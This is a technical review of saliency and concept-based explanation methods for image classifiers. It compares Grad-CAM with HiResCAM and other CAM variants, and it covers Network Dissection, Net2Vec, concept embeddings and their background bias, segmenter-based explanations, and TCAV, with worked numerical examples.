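Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the fault to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. The averaging gives each feature map a single weight, which preserves the map's spatial pattern, or inverts it if the weight is negative. If a filter responds equally to two boats but the network uses only one, the filter still adds equal heat to both.

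Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, say that averaging the gradient treats a filter as equally important everywhere in the image. That is reasonable for an object that fills the photograph, but for a small lesion in a medical scan, the gradient may be large in only a few cells, and averaging spreads it into the surrounding tissue. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) makes the same criticism using a formal rule that an input with no effect on the output should get no credit. Grad-CAM can break this rule when gradients vary across the image.

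This fault does not occur in heat maps for the last convolutional layer of networks on which CAM works, such as ResNets. It can occur in VGG-16 and in heat maps for earlier layers of a ResNet.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's remedy, high-resolution class activation mapping (HiResCAM), leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell and then adds up the results over the feature maps:

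$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y)$$

The remaining steps are those of Grad-CAM: ReLU, normalisation and enlargement. The cost is practically the same too.

For some networks, Draelos and Carin proved that this map is correct. Suppose that a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. It has one weight for every cell of every feature map, plus a constant $b_c$:

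$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y)$$

The gradient with respect to $f_k(x,y)$ is the weight $w_k^c(x,y)$. Putting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_{x,y} H_c(x,y) = S_c - b_c$$

The HiResCAM map splits the network's final sum for the class score into one term per cell. Setting a cell's activations to zero would lower the class score by exactly that cell's value in the map. HiResCAM therefore correctly gives each cell's causal effect on the score, but Grad-CAM does not, because Grad-CAM replaces $w_k^c(x,y)$ with an average over all positions.

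The proof applies to the map before ReLU and normalisation. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) points out that a normalised CAM map assigns zero to some cells that affect the output, and the same is true of HiResCAM.

With global average pooling, the gradient for feature map $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heat map as CAM. Both methods extend CAM, and they differ from each other only where the gradient varies from cell to cell.

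The guarantee lapses when the network has more than one fully connected layer after the convolutions. With a ReLU in between, the gradient describes only small changes around the current activations, and multiplying it by the activations no longer reproduces the score. A network with two cells again shows how this can fail:

$$S = 5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(5 - a_{\text{left}} - a_{\text{right}})$$

With activations (3, 3), the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so the score is 5. A small change to either cell leaves the score at 5, so both gradients are zero. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM therefore return blank maps. Yet setting one cell to zero lowers the score to 3, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0, so the network did use both cells.

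The proof does not cover VGG-16 because it has three fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that gives class-specific maps with such a guarantee for every convolutional network. For sensitive applications, they recommend using a network for which the guarantee holds, which means choosing the explanation method before training the classifier.

### How far Grad-CAM's maps are off

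Draelos and Carin measured Grad-CAM's error on Pascal VOC photographs, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that they had modified to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. For these networks, HiResCAM computes exactly which locations were used, so they measured the error as the L2 distance between each Grad-CAM map and the HiResCAM map (the square root of the sum of squared differences across all cells).

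The average distance was above zero for all 20 classes. For ResNet-34 it ranged from 0.63 for "sofa" to 3.03 for "airplane", and for DenseNet-121 from 0.70 for "potted plant" to 2.80 for "airplane". Birds and cats also had large distances, while "boat" was close to 1 in both networks. HiResCAM's distance was 0 by definition. So Grad-CAM's error does occur in trained networks on ordinary photographs. It is harder to tell from these distances how misleading the maps are, because an L2 distance does not distinguish a slightly blurred map from one that marks the wrong object.

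In one study, 42 online workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of photograph and class, without knowing which method had produced which map. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger and rounder. In 18 of the 20 classes, they also more often judged it to be more focused on the named object. For "sofa", 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM on this question and 13% favoured HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's map was therefore usually the more plausible one, despite being less faithful, and it also did slightly better overall at outlining objects.

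Grad-CAM's error can make a network look better or worse than it is. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marked only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the scene. The opposite happened when Draelos and Carin computed both maps for a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT volumes. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, but Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a sound classifier in the belief that it relied on a shortcut.

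### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which any heat in one part of the map must be wrong. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, so that the final convolutional layer had a 14 × 14 grid. They set all weights between the bottom nine rows of this grid and the first fully connected layer to zero, and kept them there throughout training on ImageNet.

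The five remaining rows still depend on much of the photograph, because each cell draws on a large patch of it. The researchers traced these patches back to the image and found that the bottom 54 of its 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. This band, which they call the dead zone, covers 24% of the image.

The network still classified photographs reasonably well. Its top class was right for 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs, against 71.5% for the same design without the mask. The right class was among its top five for 87.0%, against 90.4%. The researchers say the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

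They prepared two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For the composite set, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another of the same kind of animal. Because the joins look unnatural, they made the second set with an image generator, asking for one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, and cropped the pictures so that one animal lay mostly in the dead zone. In both sets, filters that respond to the visible animal should also respond to the unseen one, so the images are a hard test for any method that gives each feature map a single weight.

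For each map, the researchers divided the L2 norm of the part in the dead zone by the L2 norm of the whole map. The table gives the averages and shows how each method weights the feature maps.

| Method | What multiplies each feature map | Share in unseen band, composite images | Share in unseen band, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted average of the positive gradients | 28.8% | 28.5% |
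| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more weight on cells where the map is active | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the map masks the photograph | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the score when the map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | Weight found by optimising the score of the masked photograph | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Weight from the main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
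| HiResCAM | The gradient in each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LayerCAM | The positive part of the gradient in each cell | Not tested | Not tested |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | The main patterns in the gradients, cell by cell | Not tested | Not tested |

These shares are not percentages of the total heat, because the measure squares the values first. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%, the square root of the band's share of the image. Grad-CAM's 22.7% is a little under half of that, and Eigen-CAM did about as badly as the uniform map. Results varied between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM on the composite set.

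HiResCAM gives zero for any cell with no connection to the output, because that cell's gradient is zero however many layers follow, and HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient. This holds here even though Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't cover this network, which has several fully connected layers. The experiment shows that HiResCAM avoids one definite error on such a network, but not that the rest of its map is right.

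Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, pooling and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the image. If the weights are random and there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not blank, including in the ignored half. The lower bound on this value grows with the strength of the image at that place.

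The theorem has two limitations. Random weights are as likely to produce a negative value as a positive one, so the average is positive only because ReLU removes the negative values. The theorem also describes an untrained network, which the researchers name as its main limitation. The trained VGG network is therefore the more important evidence.

### Methods with one weight per feature map

All the variants in the table down to Eigen-CAM give each feature map a single weight. No single weight can turn (3, 3) into (6, 0), so none of these methods can fix the fault in the first example. They may still be better than Grad-CAM at deciding which feature maps matter.

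Grad-CAM++ is meant to produce a map that covers every instance of an object when a photograph contains several. To do this, it gives each positive gradient a coefficient derived from higher-order derivatives. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that these coefficients hardly matter. In a VGG-16 example they lay between about 0.48 and 0.53, so they acted almost like a constant factor, which disappears when software normalises the map. Across 10,000 photographs most coefficients stayed near one half, but a few reached extremes such as −1,398,101 because the formula can divide by a number close to zero. They argue that Grad-CAM++ often beats Grad-CAM in published comparisons because it ignores negative gradients, which a user can do without the coefficients.

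XGrad-CAM also averages the gradient, but weights each cell in proportion to its activation. For a network ending in one linear layer without a constant, the values in the map before the ReLU therefore add up to the class score. The individual values can still be wrong. In the two-cell example, both cells have the same activation, so XGrad-CAM returns (3, 3), as Grad-CAM does. The method also assumes that activations are never negative. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested it on a layer where they can be, and its maps for brain tumours put less heat on the tumour than a uniform map would have.

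In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) objected to Grad-CAM's use of gradients because a gradient can vanish even when a region matters, as in the example with the score of 5. They also showed a photograph in which, of three feature maps, the one with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when used to mask the image. Score-CAM therefore enlarges each feature map, scales it to between 0 and 1, multiplies the photograph by it and runs the network on the result. The more strongly the network responds to the class, the larger the map's weight.

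In a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers blanked the half of each photograph's pixels that the map ranked lowest. The average drop in the network's confidence in the class was 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. This test favours Score-CAM because Score-CAM chooses its weights by a similar kind of masking. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose not to use this measure because other researchers had found a flaw in it. In their timings, Score-CAM took about eight times as long as Grad-CAM, as it needs one run of the network per feature map.

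*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) also avoids gradients. It sets one feature map to zero and weights that map by the resulting fall in the class score, as a fraction of the original score. Of all these weights, this one has the clearest causal meaning because it comes from a change inside the network, but the change is to the whole feature map. In the two-cell example, removing the map lowers the score from 6 to 0, which gives a weight of 1 and the heat map (3, 3). The weight correctly reflects that the network used the filter, but the heat map still marks a cell that the network ignored.

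Opti-CAM searches for the combination of feature maps that, used as a mask, gives the highest class score. This favours maps that keep the pixels the score depends on, but it does not discourage heat over pixels the network cannot use, because hiding them does not change the score. That may be why Opti-CAM put more heat in the dead zone than any other method that takes the class into account.

Eigen-CAM maps the strongest common pattern in a layer's activations without using gradients or the class, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog it produces the same map for both animals. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomized the weights in the final part of the classifier, Eigen-CAM's maps did not change. The method may be useful for finding whatever stands out in a layer, but it cannot explain why the network chose a class.

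### Weights that vary from cell to cell

LayerCAM resembles HiResCAM but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. It is meant to produce usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids. On the two-cell example with weights (2, −1), it gives (6, 0), so it does not credit the right-hand cell.

Dropping negative gradients causes a different error when several filters are active in one cell. If one filter adds 4 to the score and another subtracts 4, HiResCAM gives the cell 0 and LayerCAM gives it 4. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' test with random weights, the network could no longer classify anything, but LayerCAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.27 for HiResCAM. This is probably because LayerCAM counts only positive gradients, and even random ones produce heat wherever many filters are active.

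*On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring from aerial images, used LayerCAM and HiResCAM because neither averages over space. The animals were often small, faint or partly hidden, so a blurred map would have been of little use. This reason is sensible, but HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to the object detector the study explained, which has many layers after the one used for the heat maps.

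SVD-Fusion CAM lies between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues arrange the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each value in the table with its column's average, while HiResCAM keeps the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest one to three. It then multiplies the resulting table by the feature maps cell by cell, and can combine the result with a map from an earlier layer.

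On 859 brain scans with tumours, the peak of the map lay inside the tumour 43.3% of the time, compared with 25.4% for HiResCAM and 19.9% for Grad-CAM. Most of the gain came from adding the earlier layer, since the single-layer version reached 25.8%. On Pascal VOC, where objects are much larger, the combined version reached 94.7% and HiResCAM 91.4%.

This makes SVD-Fusion CAM attractive for finding small objects, and it took only 3% longer than Grad-CAM. The evidence for its faithfulness is weaker. The strongest pattern held only 30–35% of the squared size of the gradients, so the method discards most of the information that HiResCAM keeps. When the researchers added or removed regions in the order given by each map, SVD-Fusion CAM did not reliably beat HiResCAM. On the brain scans, its combined version did worse than HiResCAM in the removal test.

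### Cells, pixels and concepts

HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells in the last convolutional layer, not to the blocks of pixels under them. In the masked VGG network, this difference is large. HiResCAM correctly gives zero to the bottom nine rows of the grid, because the network does not use those cells. After enlargement, however, the blank area covers 61% of the image, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, although only 24% is invisible to the network. The pixels in between, more than a third of the image, can affect the score through cells higher up, but the map is always blank there, whether or not they influenced the answer.

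Enlarging the map also cannot add detail that the grid lacks. In the brain scans, pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, or about 0.9 of a cell in an 8 × 8 grid. HiResCAM's peak fell inside the tumour in only 5.7% of these scans, although the network identified these tumours almost perfectly. A doctor who expected the peak to lie on the tumour might conclude that the network had used something else, but the grid was too coarse to show whether it had.

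The guarantee also does not cover what the network recognised in a cell, because HiResCAM adds the contributions of all the feature maps before it draws the heat map. A cell on a boat's waterline might get a value of 6 because a filter for hulls added 6, because a filter for water added 6, or because one added 8 and the other subtracted 2. The cell has the same colour in all three cases. The separate contributions are available before the sum, but they belong to numbered filters, and someone still has to find out which concepts, if any, those filters respond to.

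## Marking concepts pixel by pixel in a network's hidden layers

Explaining what a network detects in an image, as well as where, requires finding out which concepts its filters respond to. One way is to use a hidden layer to produce concept masks and compare them with masks people have drawn.

### One filter at a time

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared every filter in a network with 1,197 concepts. They first assembled Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 photographs with labels for scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, but those for scenes and textures apply to the whole image. The method then has four steps:

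1. Run every photograph through the network and record the feature map of filter $k$.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the filter's values exceed, counting all positions in all photographs.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotated masks, and mark the pixels where it reaches $T_k$. This gives a mask $M_k$.
4. For each concept, compare $M_k$ with the annotated mask $L$ over the whole collection:

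$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{\text{images}} |M_k \cap L|}{\sum_{\text{images}} |M_k \cup L|}$$

The sums leave out photographs that have no labels in the concept's category (object parts, for example). A filter counts as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04. The procedure needs only forward passes, with no training.

A cut-off of 0.04 looks very low, but this is partly because of the threshold in step 2. Suppose a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the filter's mask covers 0.5%. Even if every pixel in the mask belongs to the concept, the IoU is only 0.1. A "wheel detector" in this sense is a filter whose strongest responses fall on wheels more than on any other concept in the collection, and it may miss most wheels.

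Bau and colleagues asked online workers whether the labels fitted the image regions that activated each filter most. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the workers accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method's labels did worse partly because a filter can only receive a label that Broden contains.

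In another experiment, the researchers replaced the 256 feature maps of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them, a rotation of the activation space. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so concepts line up with single filters far more often than with random mixtures. But the next layer could first undo the rotation, and the network would then give the same answers. The number of detectors therefore measures how easily people can read a layer, and it can change greatly without affecting the network's behaviour.

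### Combining filters

A layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts to encode, so many concepts must depend on combinations. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, therefore learned one weight per filter for each of the 682 Broden concepts with pixel masks. At each cell of the grid, the predicted mask is

$$M(x,y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[f_k(x,y) > T_k]\Big)$$

The bracket with the threshold is 1 if filter $k$ responds strongly at that cell and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The same weights apply at every cell, so the weighted sum is a 1 × 1 convolution, a filter that combines the values of all the feature maps at one cell. The list of weights is the concept vector, also called a concept embedding.

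Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights on photographs that contain the concept and left the network itself unchanged. The loss is a weighted binary cross-entropy, which in its usual form is, for each pixel,

$$-\alpha\,L\log M - (1-\alpha)(1-L)\log(1-M)$$

Here $L$ is 1 where a person marked the concept and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the average share of the image outside the concept. If wheels fill 2% of their photographs, $\alpha$ is 0.98, so missing a wheel pixel adds 49 times as much to the loss as wrongly marking a pixel elsewhere. Without this weighting, a mask that marked almost nothing would have a low loss. To score the mask, the researchers mark the places where $M$ exceeds ½, enlarge the mask by interpolation to the size of the annotation, and compute the IoU on photographs they had not used for training.

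Take a 3 × 3 grid with a wheel in the four cells at the lower left. After thresholding, one filter responds to curved edges, a second to tyres and a third to headlights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\1&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\0&0&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Filter A marks two wheel cells and a headlight, so its IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. Filter B marks two wheel cells and nothing else, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. With weights of 2, 2 and −3, the weighted sum is

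$$2A + 2B - 3C = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&-1\\2&2&0\\2&2&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sigmoid exceeds ½ wherever the sum is positive, so the mask covers exactly the wheel and the IoU is 1.

In a second photograph, a distant wheel fills one cell and no filter responds, so the IoU is 0. The average for the two photographs is 0.5. But Network Dissection and Net2Vec both report the pooled figure, (4 + 0)/(4 + 1), or 0.8. It is higher because large objects contribute more cells to the sums. When Fong and Vedaldi scored photographs separately, the best single filter for "dog" or "train" scored 0 on many of them, often because no value passed the threshold. A gallery of the photographs with the strongest responses would not show these failures.

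In AlexNet, the combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts in the last convolutional layer and 92% in the first. Most of the exceptions had fewer than 100 training photographs or covered less than 1% of the image on average. In the last layer, scores peaked at about 16 filters for objects and about 8 for parts. Concepts also share filters. For example, one filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

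Net2Vec's original settings worked badly for object parts. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) points out that Net2Vec's average IoU for parts was below 0.05, which a mask covering the whole image can match. A loss that directly rewards overlap and different training settings gave much better masks for body parts from the same networks, so the information was already in the layer. Schwalbe also dropped the thresholding of feature maps after finding that it made no noticeable difference.

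### One photograph at a time

Net2Vec fits one global vector to all the photographs of a concept. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares such global vectors with local concept embeddings, or LoCEs, each fitted to a single photograph.

A global vector for "boat" has to separate boats from their surroundings across the training photographs, while a local vector only has to separate one boat from the rest of one picture. The local vector could do this with negative weights on filters for water if the boat is at sea, or on filters for gravel if it is in a yard. The spread of the local vectors therefore shows how much the encoding of a concept varies with its setting. Local vectors also fit peculiarities of individual photographs, since a 16 × 16 grid has only 256 cells and a layer may have several hundred filters.

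The average of many local vectors, unlike a single one, is meant for use on other photographs. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) found that these averages did slightly better than Net2Vec's global vectors, with a mean IoU of 0.48 against 0.45 in late layers.

### Foxes on roads

Most photographs of foxes also show plants, so a vector trained on them might partly represent vegetation. This is hard to avoid because the cells covering the fox in a late layer also contain information about the field around it.

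Schwalbe and colleagues tested for this with 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, a part of ImageNet with object masks. They used three convolutional classifiers, two transformer classifiers and two object detectors. They cut each object out along its mask and gave it a new background in one of three ways. The simplest was to paste it onto a photograph from Places205, a large collection of scenes. The second was to divide the background into patches around eight random points (a Voronoi diagram) and fill each patch with a piece of a scene. The third was to generate a background, such as a desert, jungle or abstract pattern, with a text-to-image model. They left out scenes that a separate classifier flagged as possibly containing the object.

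They first trained concept vectors on ordinary photographs and tested them with simple pasting on ten kinds of scene. The table shows how much the IoU on three of these differed from the IoU on arbitrary backgrounds, averaged over late layers of the seven networks. The changes are relative, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 is −10%. All columns but the last are for Net2Vec's global vectors.

| Concept | Field | Road | Engine room | Road, averaged local vectors |
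|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | +3.5% | −0.9% | −15.4% | −2.4% |
| Wild boar | +6.1% | +0.7% | −12.3% | +0.1% |
| African elephant | +5.5% | −2.2% | −15.8% | −2.8% |
| Cow | +8.8% | +0.2% | −17.9% | +0.5% |
| Boat | +18.0% | −10.9% | −37.9% | −3.8% |
| Street sign | +9.5% | −9.7% | −19.7% | −5.3% |
| Grand piano | +6.4% | −6.2% | −23.9% | −4.5% |

The paper's results only weakly support the claim, stressed in its abstract and conclusion, that concept vectors do worse on wild animals on roads. Foxes and elephants lose 1–3% on roads, and cows and wild boars lose nothing. Street signs lose much more on roads than any of these animals, although street signs normally stand beside roads. The large losses are in engine rooms and, for most concepts, in indoor scenes.

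Schwalbe and colleagues also argue that the gains on fields show vectors using the background as evidence for the animal, because an animal should be harder to pick out among plants. However, boats, street signs and grand pianos also gain on fields, and the IoU for pianos falls by 13.6% indoors, where they are usually found. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that any object is easier to separate from a plain background than from a cluttered one. The paper suggests that machinery is a difficult background because of its rich texture. For boats, waterside scenes raise the IoU by 14.0%, but open land raises it by 21.1%, so these vectors show no special dependence on water.

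Clutter does not fully explain the results. The figure for cats rises 8.4% indoors while the figure for cows falls 19.1%, as one would expect if the vectors had picked up each animal's usual surroundings.

### Bias in the examples and bias in the network

A concept vector for foxes may do poorly on unusual backgrounds because the photographs used to train it all had similar backgrounds, in which case the network itself may encode foxes perfectly well. Or the network may encode a fox on a road differently from a fox in a field. Schwalbe and colleagues distinguished these causes by training new vectors on objects with randomised backgrounds. If the loss in performance disappears with the new vectors, the original training photographs caused it, but if it remains, the network may be the cause.

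The new vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the old ones. They were better at finding objects on random backgrounds and lost little or nothing on ordinary photographs. Detection improved most for concepts such as cows, dogs and dining tables, so the training photographs for these concepts were probably biased. One new background per photograph was enough, and patchwork backgrounds did not work clearly better than simple pasting.

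The remaining losses are harder to attribute to the network. A cut-out pasted on a new scene looks unnatural, and clutter may make the task harder for any single weighted sum. Schwalbe and colleagues also leave for future work whether the networks themselves fail on the difficult backgrounds. A concept vector may miss a fox on a road while the network's later layers, which are not limited to one weighted sum, still recognise it.

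### What a high IoU establishes

A high IoU on new photographs is good evidence that a layer encodes a concept and its location in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The restriction to a weighted sum matters because a sufficiently powerful probe could find wheels even in a layer that merely copied the photograph.

Whether an IoU is high depends on the concept. Marking every pixel gives an IoU equal to the concept's share of the image, which might be 0.02 for wheels and 0.4 for sky. The size of the layer's grid also affects the score. Fong and Vedaldi got lower scores from GoogLeNet's last layer, which has a 7 × 7 grid, than from VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid, but an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 × 14 grid scored higher than VGG-16. A low IoU is therefore weak evidence that a network has not learned a concept.

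A vector with a high IoU may still have the wrong name. Net2Vec computes IoU only on photographs that contain the concept, so a wheel vector that also marks dinner plates scores lower only if a plate and a wheel appear in the same photograph. In AlexNet, the vectors for "wheel" and "bicycle" had a cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A mask that fits bicycle wheels may therefore come from a direction that represents bicycles almost as much as wheels.

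Most importantly, a high IoU shows that a layer encodes a concept, but not that the network uses it. If the next layer multiplied the outputs of filters A, B and C by zero, the wheel mask in the example would still have an IoU of 1. Testing whether the network uses the concept requires another step, such as measuring how strongly the concept vector influences a class score.

### Masks from a separate segmenter

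A separate model can now locate the wheels in an image without using the classifier's activations. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Meta that takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in an image. One part of the model estimates whether the concept is present, and the rest locates it. The high-quality part of its training data contains 52 million masks for 4 million phrases. Without training on LVIS, a standard test with many object categories, the model reached an average precision of 48.8 on it, against 38.5 for the best earlier system.

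These masks are likely to be much sharper than anything from a 14 × 14 grid, but they contain no information about the classifier. SAM 3 would draw the same masks whether the classifier relies on boats or on water. If Net2Vec fails to find hulls, the classifier may not encode them, but if SAM 3 fails to find them, that only shows a limitation of SAM 3.

SAM 3 can outline an object neatly without recognising the concept in the prompt. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, edited 2,146 images so that an object kept its outline but acquired a misleading feature, and then prompted segmenters with the wrong concept. SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of these prompts, and nearly always marked the edited object. It accepted only 7.9% when the misleading feature was the background, such as snow behind a teddy bear with the prompt "polar bear". The rate rose to 66.3% when the edit changed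 what the object was made of, as with a cloud in the shape of an aeroplane and the prompt "real airplane". Adding a language model to check the masks lowered the overall rate to 13.5%.

### Scoring the segmenter's regions

A segmenter's regions start to explain a classifier only when someone measures how they affect its output. In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) divided an image into regions using the original SAM, which outlines objects without naming them. They then hid different combinations of regions and recorded the probability the classifier assigned to its original answer.

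They score each region by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the probability when the region becomes visible, taken over every order in which the regions could appear. Suppose that an image consists of a boat and water, and that the probability of "boat" is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.3 with only the boat visible, 0.6 with only the water visible and 0.9 with both. There are two possible orders, so

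$$\phi_{\text{boat}} = \tfrac12\big[(0.3-0.1)+(0.9-0.6)\big] = 0.25$$

$$\phi_{\text{water}} = \tfrac12\big[(0.6-0.1)+(0.9-0.3)\big] = 0.55$$

The values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The water accounts for most of that rise, which would reveal the shortcut that the segmenter's masks alone could not.

The number of combinations doubles with each added region, so Sun and colleagues sample them, but running ResNet-50 on enough samples still took over 24 hours for one image. They instead train a small substitute for each image. The substitute takes a list of the visible regions and feeds its result into the classifier's final layer. This cuts the time to about four minutes, but the Shapley values then describe the substitute, so their accuracy depends on how well it imitates the classifier.

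To test the explanations, the researchers revealed regions in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability. On ImageNet, Explain Any Concept scored 83.4, against 76.6 for the next best method, LIME, which fits a linear model to the effects of hiding parts of the image. Six graduate students also compared explanations of 200 images, with three judging each image. In 137 cases, at least two of the three preferred Explain Any Concept. Some of this success may come from the regions and not the scoring, because the other methods were limited to patches of similar colour. Whole objects are more pleasant to look at than fragments, and revealing one all at once can raise the probability quickly. Grad-CAM was not among the methods compared.

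The regions also limit what the method can find. A score for the water region, like a heat map, does not show what in the water the classifier used. A cue that is not an object, such as the padding around the aeroplanes in Pascal VOC, might not become a region.

### Checking concepts one at a time

Perturbation can also test whether systems that report concepts depend on the right evidence. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audited two such systems on 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections. One was MedSAM, a segmenter for medical images, and the other was a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt about lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. For each photograph, the researchers blacked out 50 combinations of about seven regions and recorded how each system's response to each concept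 changed.

They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much the masking affected a concept's evidence and how much the response changed. To measure stability, they added a printed date or a hospital logo to the photograph and computed the IoU between the important regions before and after. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the four collections.

| System and concept | Faithfulness | Stability with date | Stability with logo |
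|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, lesions | 0.41–0.62 | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 |
| MedSAM, vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 |
| MedSAM, optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 |
| Vision-language model, lesions | 0.18–0.45 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Vision-language model, vessels | 0.58–0.71 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Vision-language model, optic disc | 0.17–0.38 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

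Neither system was reliable for all three concepts, so an overall grade for either would mislead. Measuring stability alone is also not enough, because a system that ignored the photograph would be perfectly stable. A printed date hardly affected the vision-language model's responses about lesions, for example, but hiding the evidence for lesions did not reliably affect them either.

The audit is small, and its seven regions per photograph are very coarse for lesions, which are often tiny. Mollapour and colleagues state that it gives no causal proof. It tested the systems that supply the concepts, not a diagnostic classifier, so even the strong result for vessels does not show whether any diagnosis depends on them.

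## Finding concept directions and scoring their influence

Several methods try to find out whether a network uses a concept that one of its layers encodes. They measure how a class score responds when the activations change along a concept vector.

### TCAV step by step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best known of these methods, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter for the class "zebra":

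1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. About 30 photographs of a concept are sometimes enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the probe's decision boundary (its normal), pointing towards the striped photographs. Scaled to length 1, this is the concept vector $v$.
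5. For each zebra photograph $x$, with activations $h(x)$, compute the directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score $g_c$ changes as the activations move along $v$:

$$d(x) = \nabla g_c(h(x)) \cdot v$$

6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which $d(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the concept vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is (2, −1), the derivative along the concept vector is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" would raise the score. If the gradient for another photograph is (1, −1), the derivative is −0.2. If 90 of 100 photographs have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.9.

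Even two random sets of photographs produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed this test. Of the textures whose vectors passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

TCAV can also suggest why a network makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded mild cases as 2.

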